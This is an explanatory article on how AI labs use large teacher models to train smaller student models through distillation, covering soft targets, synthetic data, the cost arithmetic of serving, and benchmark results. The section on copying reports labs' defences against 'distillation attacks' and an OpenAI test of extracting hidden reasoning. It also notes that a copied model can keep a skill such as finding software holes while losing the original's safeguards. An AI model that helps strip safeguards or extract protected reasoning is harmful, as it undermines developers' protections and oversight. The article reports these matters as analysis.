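# Large AI models that labs keep as teachers for the smaller models they sell

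## What a teacher model is and what has to be shown

A teacher model is a machine-learning model whose outputs, probabilities or judgements developers use to train another model, the student. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Developers call this training distillation, and it is common among the companies that build large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A company can train one very large model, use it to improve smaller ones, and sell only the smaller ones. Alternatively, it may sell the large model for a few months and then withdraw it.

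Commentators often conclude from this that the public cannot test the best existing models. That conclusion depends on several steps, and people tend to treat evidence for one step as evidence for all of them.

### Why a larger model costs more to run

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. To produce text, software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 runs.

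The parameters are the numbers inside the model that determine those scores. During training, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens and keeps adjusting the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Inference means running the finished model for its users. The developer pays for a training run once, but inference costs grow with every token customers send or receive. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) say in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study done mostly at Apple, that a language model's inference typically costs significantly more than its pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

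A model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, so a model ten times as large needs about ten times the computation per token. Many recent models reduce this computation with a design called mixture of experts, in which a small router sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. The parameters a token passes through are called the active parameters. Their number largely determines the computation per token, although the hardware still has to hold all the model's parameters in memory.

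*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's technical report on two such models, gives both figures. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active. By the rule above, Pro needs about 98 billion operations per token and Flash about 26 billion. Pro therefore has 5.6 times as many parameters as Flash and needs about 3.8 times as much computation per token.

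The rule is approximate because a model also has to relate each new token to all the earlier ones, and that work grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs only 27 percent as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters. A larger model can therefore need less computation than an older, smaller one, so nobody can infer a model's size directly from its price or speed.

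### How a large model teaches a small one

The idea is older than language models. *Model compression* (Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) showed how to compress ensembles into small, fast models, usually without significant loss in performance. The most accurate classifiers of the time were often ensembles, which combined the predictions of hundreds or thousands of models, but these were too large and slow for a search engine or a hearing aid.

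Nine years later Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, credited that work, extended it and named the technique distillation. They compared training and deployment to the stages of an insect's life, in which the larva is built for feeding and the adult for travel and reproduction. They argued that developers should be willing to train a very cumbersome model and then transfer what it has learned to a small one for users. So the technique's purpose from the start was to have a large model for the lab and a small one for the public.

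**Soft targets.** Ordinary training gives the student one fact per position, namely which token came next. A teacher can supply its full set of probabilities over all the tokens that might have come next, and these are the soft targets. Often the teacher is so confident that the other probabilities are nearly zero and have almost no effect on training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the logits $z_i$ by a number $T$, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

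$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. The student's loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is a weighted average of two terms:

$$L = \alpha\, T^2\, H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\, H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big), \qquad H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

Here $p$ is the teacher's probabilities, $q$ is the student's, $y$ is the distribution that puts all its weight on the correct answer, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the terms. The training signal from the soft targets shrinks as $1/T^2$, so the factor $T^2$ keeps a change of temperature from upsetting that balance.

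Suppose the text is "She drank her tea from a" and the next token in the training data is "cup". The teacher gives "cup" 0.95, "mug" 0.04 and "hat" 0.01, and the student gives them 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20. The ordinary loss is $-\ln 0.70$, or 0.36. It stays at 0.36 if the student's figures for "mug" and "hat" are swapped, so it doesn't penalize the student for rating "hat" above "mug". The soft loss does, and at temperature 1 the swap removes about 9 percent of the student's excess loss over a perfect copy of the teacher. At temperature 3, the teacher's figures soften to 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14 (the numbers come from a three-class example in *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015)), and the same swap removes about 22 percent.

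Hinton and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. Comparing 74 with 146 somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the network that made 146 errors had none of the usual protections against overfitting and the large one had several. A second test gives stronger evidence. The researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images, and after they corrected a single bias setting, the student still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

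For language models, the same loss applies at every token position, and the temperature is less necessary. Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at $T = 1$, and training on soft targets alone worked about as well as the best mixture of the two loss terms.

This method needs access to the teacher's internals, or at least to its probabilities. The teacher and student must also share a vocabulary, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out. Storing the soft targets takes a lot of space. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per number, the soft targets for a trillion tokens of text would fill 200 petabytes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says a developer can store only the highest-scoring tokens, or run the teacher and student side by side and store nothing. Developers call the second approach codistillation when it happens during the student's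 pretraining.

**Synthetic data.** The teacher can also write the student's training text. Suppose a developer has 10,000 programming problems, each with automatic tests. The teacher writes eight solutions to each problem, the developer discards those that fail the tests, and the student trains on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss. The student gets the teacher's text but not its probabilities. *SODA* (2026) calls training on teacher-written text the standard baseline when a developer has access only to the teacher's answers.

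A token of text carries less information than a soft target, because it is a single draw from the probability distribution that the soft target gives in full. Filtering the teacher's solutions with tests makes up for some of this. If the teacher solves a problem on 40 percent of its attempts, nearly all the solutions that pass the tests are correct, so the student trains on work well above the teacher's average. A student trained this way need not end up far behind the teacher.

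In **scoring**, the student produces several answers to a question, and the teacher grades them or picks the better of two. Reinforcement learning then makes the student more likely to produce the kind of answer that scored high. Some developers use a general model to do the grading, and others train a separate reward model that outputs only a score.

Some kinds of score require access to the teacher's internals, but a written verdict does not. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the student feedback on its own answers using only the text the teacher produces. For *Motif 3* (2026), the developers ran the student's text through a teacher and recorded the log probability the teacher gave each of the student's tokens. This method needs only one number per token, whereas soft targets would need one for every entry in the vocabulary, but an ordinary chat window does not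 supply even that number.

People use the word distillation for all three methods. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* defines it as one model learning from data that another produced, which can be answers, reasoning or judgements about which answers are better. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* contrasts the older technical meaning with the colloquial one, which is training a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs. If a company says only that it "distilled" one model into another, readers can't tell what the second model learned from.

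A company that owns the teacher can use every one of these methods. It also has the teacher's full written reasoning, which OpenAI is careful to keep from outsiders. Rivals who query a model through its public interface mostly get only the final text. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on this kind of distillation by outsiders, and says the process cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. That may well be true for outsiders, but it does not establish a limit for a lab that trains on its own model.

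A teacher also doesn't have to be larger than its student. In the speech-recognition experiment of Hinton and colleagues, the teacher was the average of ten networks, each built exactly like the baseline. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes a current version in which the developer copies one model several times, trains each copy for a different skill, and then distils the copies back into a single model of the same size. DeepSeek built V4 in a similar way, using separate experts in mathematics, coding and other fields as teachers. A developer can therefore truthfully say that its public model had teachers even if none of them was larger. A student can also outperform its teacher, as Busbridge and colleagues found in some cases.

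### Four claims that reports run together

A story about a hidden teacher usually contains four claims:

1. The company trained a larger model than the one it sells.
2. It never sold that larger model, or it withdrew it.
3. It used the larger model to train the public one.
4. The larger model is much more capable than the public one.

A company can have a larger model without hiding it. For example, an invented company, Northgate, might train a model called Large, with 400 billion active parameters, and a model called Small, with 40 billion, and sell both, with Large at ten times the price.

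Suppose instead that Northgate keeps Large for internal use because of its running costs. But the team behind Small started earlier, trained it on web text and human-written examples, and never ran Large, so Small learned nothing from Large.

Now suppose that Large also writes and grades 50 million coding problems, and Small trains on them. Large is now a teacher in the full sense, and Northgate doesn't sell it. When both models are tested on the same 100 unseen problems, Large solves 71 and Small solves 69. Small comes this close because it had a longer course of reinforcement learning and fresher data. Anyone who assumed that Northgate was keeping a larger model to teach the one it sells would be right, but they would be wrong to think that customers were getting a much weaker model.

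The order is not strict, either. Large could have scored 95 in the version where it taught Small nothing.

Press accounts can blur the difference between what a lab could do and what it has done. The trade site Techzine wrote in 2026 that Anthropic "can reduce" its massive Mythos and Fable models to an Opus, Sonnet or Haiku, the company's smaller lines. The article cites no source. Read strictly, the claim is only that Anthropic could do this, but a hurried reader will conclude that it did.

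A developer's signed statement, such as Meta's naming of Llama 4 Behemoth as a teacher, is the best evidence that a larger model existed and taught a smaller one, since only the developer can know. It is weaker evidence that the larger model was much more capable, because the developer picks the tests. Much of the story of Claude 3.5 Opus depends on anonymous sources, which can make a claim more likely but cannot settle it. Laws that oblige companies to report on models they don't sell could establish that such a model exists and how its owner uses it, but only to the extent that the laws require those details.

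The public record of products is enough to establish whether a lab sold a model and later withdrew it. A sale also allows independent testing, which a leak does not. While OpenAI was selling GPT-4.5, outsiders could test it and compare it with smaller models without relying on the company's figures.

Prices and release dates are much weaker evidence. A small model that arrives soon after a large one, at a fraction of the price and with similar scores, may have been trained by a teacher, but better hardware, a more efficient design or a thinner profit margin could also explain the pattern. Distillation experiments can measure with some precision how much of a teacher's ability a student keeps, but they cannot show whether a given company had a teacher.

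## The cost arithmetic: when it pays to train a large model and sell a small one

The usual explanation for selling the student and keeping the teacher is money. Helen Toner (2026), a researcher on AI policy, told the US Senate's judiciary committee that major AI companies routinely distil their most advanced models because smaller ones are cheaper to run and easier to use. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the same routine at frontier labs, the companies with the most advanced models. Two rules of thumb are enough to estimate when this pays. By these estimates, it clearly makes financial sense to sell a small model, but it is much less clear whether a company needs a teacher to make it.

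### Counting the operations

Running a model takes, as before, about 2 operations per active parameter for each token. During training the developer must also work out how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, treat both figures as standard. With $N$ active parameters, $D$ training tokens and $S$ tokens served to users, the two costs are:

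$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND, \qquad C_{\text{serve}} \approx 2NS$$

In this example, a developer trains a teacher with 1 trillion active parameters and a student with 100 billion, each on 20 trillion tokens. The teacher generates 1 trillion of the student's training tokens. These are round numbers, not estimates of any company's models.

- Training the teacher takes $6 \times 10^{12} \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations.
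- Training the student takes a tenth of that, $1.2 \times 10^{25}$.
- Writing the student's trillion tokens takes $2 \times 10^{12} \times 10^{12} = 2 \times 10^{24}$.

If the teacher already exists, making the student takes $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The student then uses $2 \times 10^{11}$ operations per served token instead of the teacher's $2 \times 10^{12}$, a saving of $1.8 \times 10^{12}$. These savings equal the computation used to make the student after about 7.8 trillion served tokens ($1.4 \times 10^{25} / 1.8 \times 10^{12}$).

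At a billion tokens a day that would take 21 years, and at 100 billion a day it would take 11 weeks. A large lab probably reaches that total quickly. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens from suspected copiers alone.

The break-even point depends on the size ratio between the models but not on their absolute size. If the teacher is $r$ times as large as the student and writes $G$ tokens, then:

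$$S^* = \frac{3D + rG}{r - 1}$$

$D$ is the number of tokens used to train the student. The formula gives the 7.8 trillion above when $r = 10$ and 62 trillion when $r = 2$, so the switch is much harder to justify when the teacher is only twice the student's size.

The break-even point also depends on the method of distillation. *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024), a report from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that labs filter a teacher's solutions and throw away many of the tokens it writes. If the developer keeps one token in four, the teacher has to write 4 trillion tokens, and the break-even point moves to 11 trillion. Producing soft targets for all 20 trillion training tokens would take $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, a third as many as the teacher's own training, and would move the break-even point to 29 trillion. Neither change alters the conclusion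 for a company with heavy traffic.

### Charging the student for its teacher

These figures all leave out the $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations used to make the teacher. Leaving them out is correct if the lab has the teacher anyway, because it has used those operations whichever model it sells.

If the lab instead builds the teacher only to make this one student, the compute to recover rises to $1.34 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and the student must serve about 74 trillion tokens before its savings cover that. Even this estimate is too favorable, because it counts savings relative to serving a large model that the lab never meant to sell.

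The relevant alternative to distillation is training the same small model without a teacher. Both versions cost the same to serve, so the lab can't recover the teacher's cost through savings on serving, however much traffic the model gets. A teacher built for one student is worth training only if it improves the student more than spending the same computation on the student directly would.

### Training the small model for longer

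The simplest way to spend them is to give the small model more text. Researchers estimate what this buys with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that relates a model's loss to its size and its training data. Sardana and colleagues start from the one in DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022:

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as the training data grows, so a small model can make up for its size with more data, up to a point. The formula gives a loss of 1.801 for the example's teacher and 1.841 for the small model trained alone on the same 20 trillion tokens. The small model would need about 271 trillion tokens to reach 1.801.

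| Plan | Operations before launch | Operations per served token | Total after 100 trillion served tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the large model and sell it | $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ | $2 \times 10^{12}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Train the large model, distil it, sell the small one | $1.34 \times 10^{26}$ | $2 \times 10^{11}$ | $1.54 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Train the small model alone on 20 trillion tokens | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ | $2 \times 10^{11}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{25}$ |
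| Train the small model alone on 271 trillion tokens | $1.63 \times 10^{26}$ | $2 \times 10^{11}$ | $1.83 \times 10^{26}$ |

By the formula, the models in the first and last rows are equally good. The small one, trained without a teacher, costs more to train, but its total cost falls below the large one's after about 24 trillion served tokens. High serving costs are therefore a good reason to sell a small model even without a teacher, so the sale of a small model is not evidence that the lab also trained a large one.

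Sardana and colleagues, then at the software company Databricks, make the general case for this approach, which the field calls overtraining. In one example, a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens. Instead training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data cuts total operations by 28 percent. Patel and colleagues describe GPT-4o and Meta's Llama models as overtrained.

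If the teacher already exists, generating its trillion tokens of text takes $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, enough to train the small model on about 3.3 trillion more tokens instead. By the same formula, that extra training would close only 8 percent of the gap between the small model's loss and the large one's. Good text from the teacher should easily close more of it.

If the lab has to build the teacher for this one student, the same money could instead train the student on about 203 trillion more tokens, which would close 95 percent of the gap. Distillation would have to close more than that to be worth it. If five such students shared the teacher's cost, distillation would only have to close more than about 53 percent.

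So the cost is hardest to justify in the case people tend to imagine, where a lab secretly trains a large model only to teach one product. Busbridge and colleagues reached the same conclusion from experiments. They advise ordinary training if a developer wants one student and has no teacher. If the teacher already exists or will have several uses, distillation is more efficient until the student has enough data or computation for ordinary training to catch up, and that amount grows with the student's size. Their models had at most 12.6 billion parameters and learned from soft targets, so the finding doesn't directly cover a teacher that writes solutions to programming problems or grades answers.

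In practice, a lab can usually find several uses for a large model. Patel and colleagues note that labs can spread its training cost over paying users and internal work on later models. A company that sells the large model for six months and distils three smaller ones from it can spread that cost much more widely than one that builds a teacher for a single student.

The figure of 271 trillion tokens is not very reliable. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, from 150 million to 6 billion parameters, to see whether small models stop improving during very long training runs. They found no point at which improvement stopped, and the smallest model was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter. But the improvement was slower than the Chinchilla formula implies, probably because DeepMind had fitted the formula almost entirely to shorter runs.

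They then refitted the formula to their own runs, adding longer and longer ones. Putting their coefficients into the example gives these answers for how much text the small model needs:

- about 430 trillion tokens, from runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter
- about 1,000 trillion, from runs of up to 250
- no finite amount, from all the runs

With the last set of coefficients, the small model could not match the large one no matter how many tokens it was trained on. The 203 trillion extra tokens that closed 95 percent of the gap in the earlier calculation would close only about 33 percent. These numbers extrapolate from models of at most 6 billion parameters to one of a trillion, and the published coefficients are rounded, so none of them is a forecast. They do show that the case against building a teacher depends on a formula that may well overestimate the benefit of long training.

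Finding enough text is also a problem. Sardana and colleagues assume a developer with plenty of data and not enough computing power. But 271 trillion tokens is 18 times the 15 trillion that Meta used to train Llama 3. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that labs had used up the good textbooks and documentation, and that most of what remained was of lower quality. A lab in that position can't extend training just by adding computing power. It also has to repeat old text or have a large model write new text, and the second option again requires a teacher.

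### Costs missing from the operation count

An operation can cost more when a model generates text for users than it does in training, because less of the chips' capacity is used. Developers typically use 40 to 60 percent of their chips' arithmetic capacity in training, but the figure can fall to about 1 percent during text generation, according to measurements that Sardana and colleagues cite.

The time it takes to fetch parameters from memory limits how fast a model can generate an answer. To produce one token, the chips must fetch every parameter that the token passes through. They do about 2 operations with each parameter and then wait for the next, although a modern AI chip could do hundreds of operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Reading a prompt doesn't have this problem because the model can process all the prompt's tokens at once, whereas it must generate an answer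 one token at a time, since each token depends on the one before.

The remedy is to serve many users together in a batch, so that the chips fetch each parameter once and use it for everyone in the group. This works well for a popular model, but when a model has few users, most of the hardware sits idle and still costs the same.

Suppose the machine that holds the large model costs its owner $200 an hour. With ten users at a time, each receiving 50 tokens a second, it produces 1.8 million tokens an hour, at a cost of $111 per million. With 1,000 users at the same speed, the cost falls to $1.11 per million, although each token takes the same number of operations. A high price can therefore keep a large model's cost per token high, because it drives away the users who would share the cost of the machine.

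Low utilisation generally strengthens the case for a small model. If an operation costs 50 times as much in generation as in training, each output token the student serves saves the equivalent of $9 \times 10^{13}$ training operations. The trillion tokens the teacher writes also become 50 times as expensive, equivalent to $10^{26}$ training operations, which is nearly as much as training the teacher. Even so, the break-even point falls from 8 trillion served tokens to about 1.2 trillion. Sardana and colleagues found a similar effect for longer training. A 70-billion-parameter model serving 2 trillion tokens used only 1.3 percent more operations than the best alternative of equal quality, but cost 36 percent more.

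The teacher's output need not be that expensive, because nobody is waiting for it. A lab can run thousands of problems through the teacher in one large batch and collect the solutions the next morning, so even a model far too slow for chat can be a good teacher. If batching lowers the cost of an operation to 5 times what it is in training, the student breaks even after about 0.24 trillion output tokens.

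Reinforcement learning adds another cost, because the model has to generate its own attempts before it can learn from them. In a run with 100 million attempts of 20,000 tokens each, generating the attempts and training on them would take about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations for the large model and a tenth of that for the small one. The real cost is higher than these counts suggest for both models, because much of the work is generation, which is slow. With the same chips, the lab can give the small model ten times as many attempts. It may reasonably leave the large model good enough to write and grade training examples but unpolished for customers. In that case, the small model could end up better than the large one at the tasks it practised.

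The last missing cost is the revenue a lab gives up by not using its chips for something else. When a lab has more demand than hardware, each token from the large model uses capacity that could have produced about ten tokens from the small one. Selling the large model then makes sense only if customers will pay at least ten times as much per token. Some would surely pay that for a much better model, an objection made in the reports about Claude 3.5 Opus. But a model that is only slightly better would earn less than the small one on the same chips, even if its price covered its running costs.

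### When newer hardware changes the answer

Suppose the example's teacher is a mixture-of-experts model with 8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 1 trillion for each token. At one byte each, the parameters take up 8 trillion bytes of memory. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips holds about 1.1 trillion bytes, so the lab needs at least eight such servers to run the teacher. For every token, the chips must also pass intermediate results between servers, over links much slower than those inside a server. A student a tenth of the size, with 800 billion total parameters, fits in one server.

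Nvidia's later GB200 NVL72 connects 72 chips in one rack with fast links and gives them about 13 trillion bytes of memory. The same teacher fits in a single rack, with about 5 trillion bytes left over for users' conversations. The lab can now serve it in larger batches at a higher speed.

Quantisation, a software technique that Sardana and colleagues mention, can have the same effect. It stores each parameter in fewer bits, typically 4 or 8 instead of 16 or 32. At 4 bits the teacher would need only 4 trillion bytes, though such coarse rounding can reduce quality somewhat.

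For this reason, whether a model is too expensive to serve depends on the machines and the year. A lab might have had a sound commercial reason to withhold a model in 2024 but not in 2026. By then, though, it may have a newer model that outperforms the old one at every size, so the withheld model may never go on sale.

### Fear of copying

Besides cost, a lab may restrict a large model to its own staff to keep rivals from training on the model's answers. A rival who could do so would avoid much of the cost of developing such a model from scratch.

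The labs worry about copying. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) describes covert, industrial-scale campaigns to extract one model's capabilities and replicate them in another. The company reports early evidence that its new defences have cut the data copiers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. In passages The Tribune quotes, Anthropic says copying lets companies mimic frontier capabilities "for a fraction of the development time and cost", and acknowledges giving up significant revenue by turning away suspect traffic.

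OpenAI followed on 20 November, the date given by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*. OpenAI mentions intellectual property but puts more weight on safety. Someone who copies a model can acquire its skill at, for example, finding holes in software without the safeguards that make the original refuse to help with an attack. In an internal test, attempts to recover the hidden reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones.

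The companies made these measurements themselves, and both have an interest in the subject because they have pressed the US government to act against Chinese copiers. The figures describe defences around models that outsiders can query, so these are models the labs chose to guard while selling them rather than keep off the market. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July that technology could solve the problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). A company that believes this has less reason to give up sales by withholding a model.

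Labs can also withhold part of the output. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google probably stopped showing users Gemini's reasoning because it feared distillation. Hiding the reasoning deprives copiers of the most useful training material, while customers still get the model's answers. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* speculates that the fight against copying could also encourage more limited releases, though this is a journalist's forecast rather than a lab's account of its own decisions.

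Selling only the student would still let rivals copy some of what the teacher knew. If the student is nearly as good as the teacher, they get nearly everything. A much weaker student protects the teacher better, but the lab gives up whatever customers would have paid for the better model. Fear of copying is therefore most plausible as a motive when the gap between teacher and student is large, which is also when withholding the teacher costs the most in lost sales.

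The two motives should lead to different behavior. A lab that holds a model back because it is expensive to run has a reason to release it when better hardware arrives, or to sell it earlier at a very high price. Cheaper hardware doesn't reduce the risk of copying, so a lab worried about that would more likely offer the model to a few customers it trusts, or wait until it has a better model and no longer minds if rivals match the old one.

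## What experiments show a student keeps of its teacher

Whether a teacher is worth its cost depends on how much of its advantage the student acquires. A lab that already has a large model can benefit even if the student gains only a modest part of that advantage, but a lab that builds a teacher for a single student needs it to gain nearly all of it. Students often come close to their teachers in mathematics and programming, the subjects researchers test most, but there is much less evidence about other abilities.

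### A formula for the student's loss

Busbridge and colleagues studied distillation during pretraining with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, using up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. To isolate the teacher's effect, they gave the students soft targets alone, on text the teachers had not seen. They then fitted a formula to the results:

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\,\widetilde{L}_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

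$L_S$ is the student's loss and $L_T$ is the teacher's. The student has $N_S$ parameters and trains on $D_S$ tokens, and $\widetilde{L}_S$ is the loss it would reach with the same number of tokens but no teacher. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their runs. The student's loss therefore equals the teacher's plus a gap that shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens.

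Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers of many sizes and found that a teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's own loss. A small teacher trained for a long time can therefore be as useful as a large one, and nobody can work out a teacher's size from the quality of its student.

The formula is better for predicting trends than for predicting how close a particular student will get to its teacher. It matches the measured losses to within about 1 percent, but the losses of the two models in the cost example differed by only 2.2 percent, so an error of 1 percent would be almost half the gap. If all the constants are positive, the formula also always gives the student a higher loss than its teacher, yet some students in the study did better than their teachers.

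Based on these trends, the study advises a lab that has no teacher and wants only one student to train the student without one. If the lab builds a teacher anyway, the most efficient one is only slightly larger than the student, because running a much larger teacher over the student's training text takes too much compute. So a lab with a teacher ten times the size of its student probably had other reasons to build it.

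### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Under the formula, a better teacher can also produce a worse student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. Improving the teacher lowers $L_T$ but increases the shortfall, because a more capable model is harder for a small one to imitate. To take invented numbers, if a lab replaces a teacher that has a loss of 2.40 with one that has a loss of 2.30, and the student's shortfall grows from 0.05 to 0.18, the student's loss rises from 2.45 to 2.48. Busbridge and colleagues found in their runs that improving the teacher past a certain point made the student worse.

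*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that a student's size determines the best size for its teacher. To look for such a rule, the researchers removed parameters from language models and distilled each original into its cut-down version. Busbridge and colleagues attribute the capacity gap to how well each model can learn, not to size alone. They treat a rule about size as a special case that holds when every teacher has the most efficient balance of parameters and training text.

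This gives a lab with a very large teacher reason to expect diminishing returns from soft targets. The effect may be weaker when the teacher writes solutions instead, because the lab can choose which ones the student trains on, but these pretraining experiments didn't test that.

### Distilling a reasoning model

DeepSeek's R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used R1 to generate 800,000 training examples, then trained six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on them. The company did not apply reinforcement learning to these students.

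DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without R1's examples. The table compares it with the distilled model of the same size. AIME is an American high-school mathematics contest, MATH-500 is a set of somewhat easier problems, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems. The last column gives the share of the gap between the reinforcement-learning model and R1 that distillation closed.

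| Test | 32B, reinforcement learning | 32B, distilled from R1 | R1 itself | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 78% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 47% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 43% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 | 66% |

These are large gains for a student that only imitated text, but percentage scores can make the remaining gap look smaller than it is. On Codeforces, a programming-contest site with chess-like ratings, R1 scored 2029 and the 32B student 1691. By the usual rating formula, a competitor with that lead finishes ahead about seven times in eight.

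The 32B student needs much less memory than R1 but saves little computation per token, because all 32 billion of its parameters are active, compared with 37 billion of R1's. The 7B student needs about a fifth of R1's computation per token, and it scored 55.5 on AIME, 24 points below R1. The 1.5B student scored 83.9 on MATH-500 but only 33.8 on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options would score 25.

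A student's starting model matters as well as its size. A 70-billion-parameter Llama student scored 70.0 on AIME, slightly below the 32B Qwen student and about the same as a 14B Qwen student.

Other researchers have also got better results than DeepSeek from reinforcement learning on this Qwen model. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares one of their models, DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B, with DeepSeek's distilled 32B model. DAPO averaged 93.6 percent on three tests and the distilled model 91.4. A second reinforcement-learning model averaged only 85.1, probably because its training problems were too easy. The quality of the reinforcement learning therefore mattered more than the choice between it and distillation. All three averages are high, though, and tests this easy make it hard to tell good models apart.

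Distillation has a clearer advantage for smaller models, because a teacher can supply worked solutions to problems that the student would never have solved by itself. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning works only if the model already has a reasonable chance of finding a correct answer. If a model tries a problem 16 times and fails every time, it has no success to learn from. DeepSeek had similar trouble in early experiments with a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model. The models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer, and their AIME scores didn't improve meaningfully.

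A student may not need many of its teacher's answers. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) used R1's answers to only 920 past AIME problems, including the roughly 15 percent that R1 got wrong.

### Grading the student's own text

A student trained only on its teacher's text isn't trained on its own mistakes, so it gets no practice in recovering from errors that the teacher wouldn't make.

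On-policy distillation addresses this. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to choose each of the student's tokens. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for this kind of training, says the teacher can be too large to load beside the student. Each token's score is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t)$$

where $\pi_T(y_t)$ and $\pi_S(y_t)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $y_t$ after the same preceding text. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.3, and training makes that choice less likely. If the student gave it 0.20 and the teacher gives it 0.60, the score is +1.1. Reinforcement learning with an answer key usually supplies one score for an answer of several thousand tokens, whereas this method supplies one for every token.

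The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) measures the difference this makes. Alibaba's Qwen team put its largest models through four stages of further training after pretraining, then used them as teachers for the smaller ones. It calls this strong-to-weak distillation and reports that it took a tenth of the computing time of the full four stages. In a separate test, the team took an 8B model that had already trained on teacher-written text and continued its training in two ways, using only mathematics and programming questions:

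| | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU hours | | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results in about a tenth of the GPU hours, not counting those used to train the teacher. The starting model had already learned from teacher-written text, so the experiment doesn't compare having a teacher with having none.

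The Qwen team also argues that distillation extended the range of problems the student could solve. It measured the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. On AIME 2024, that share stayed at 90.0 percent after reinforcement learning and rose to 93.3 percent after distillation. But each year's two AIME exams contain 30 problems in total, so this increase and the one on AIME 2025, from 83.3 to 86.7 percent, each amount to one problem. The higher average scores are much stronger evidence.

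Developers have since adopted the method widely. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) names MiMo and GLM-5 as other model families that use it. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies it earlier in training. The student continues passages of ordinary text and the teacher scores the continuations, so the developer needs no answer key.

### When a stronger teacher teaches nothing

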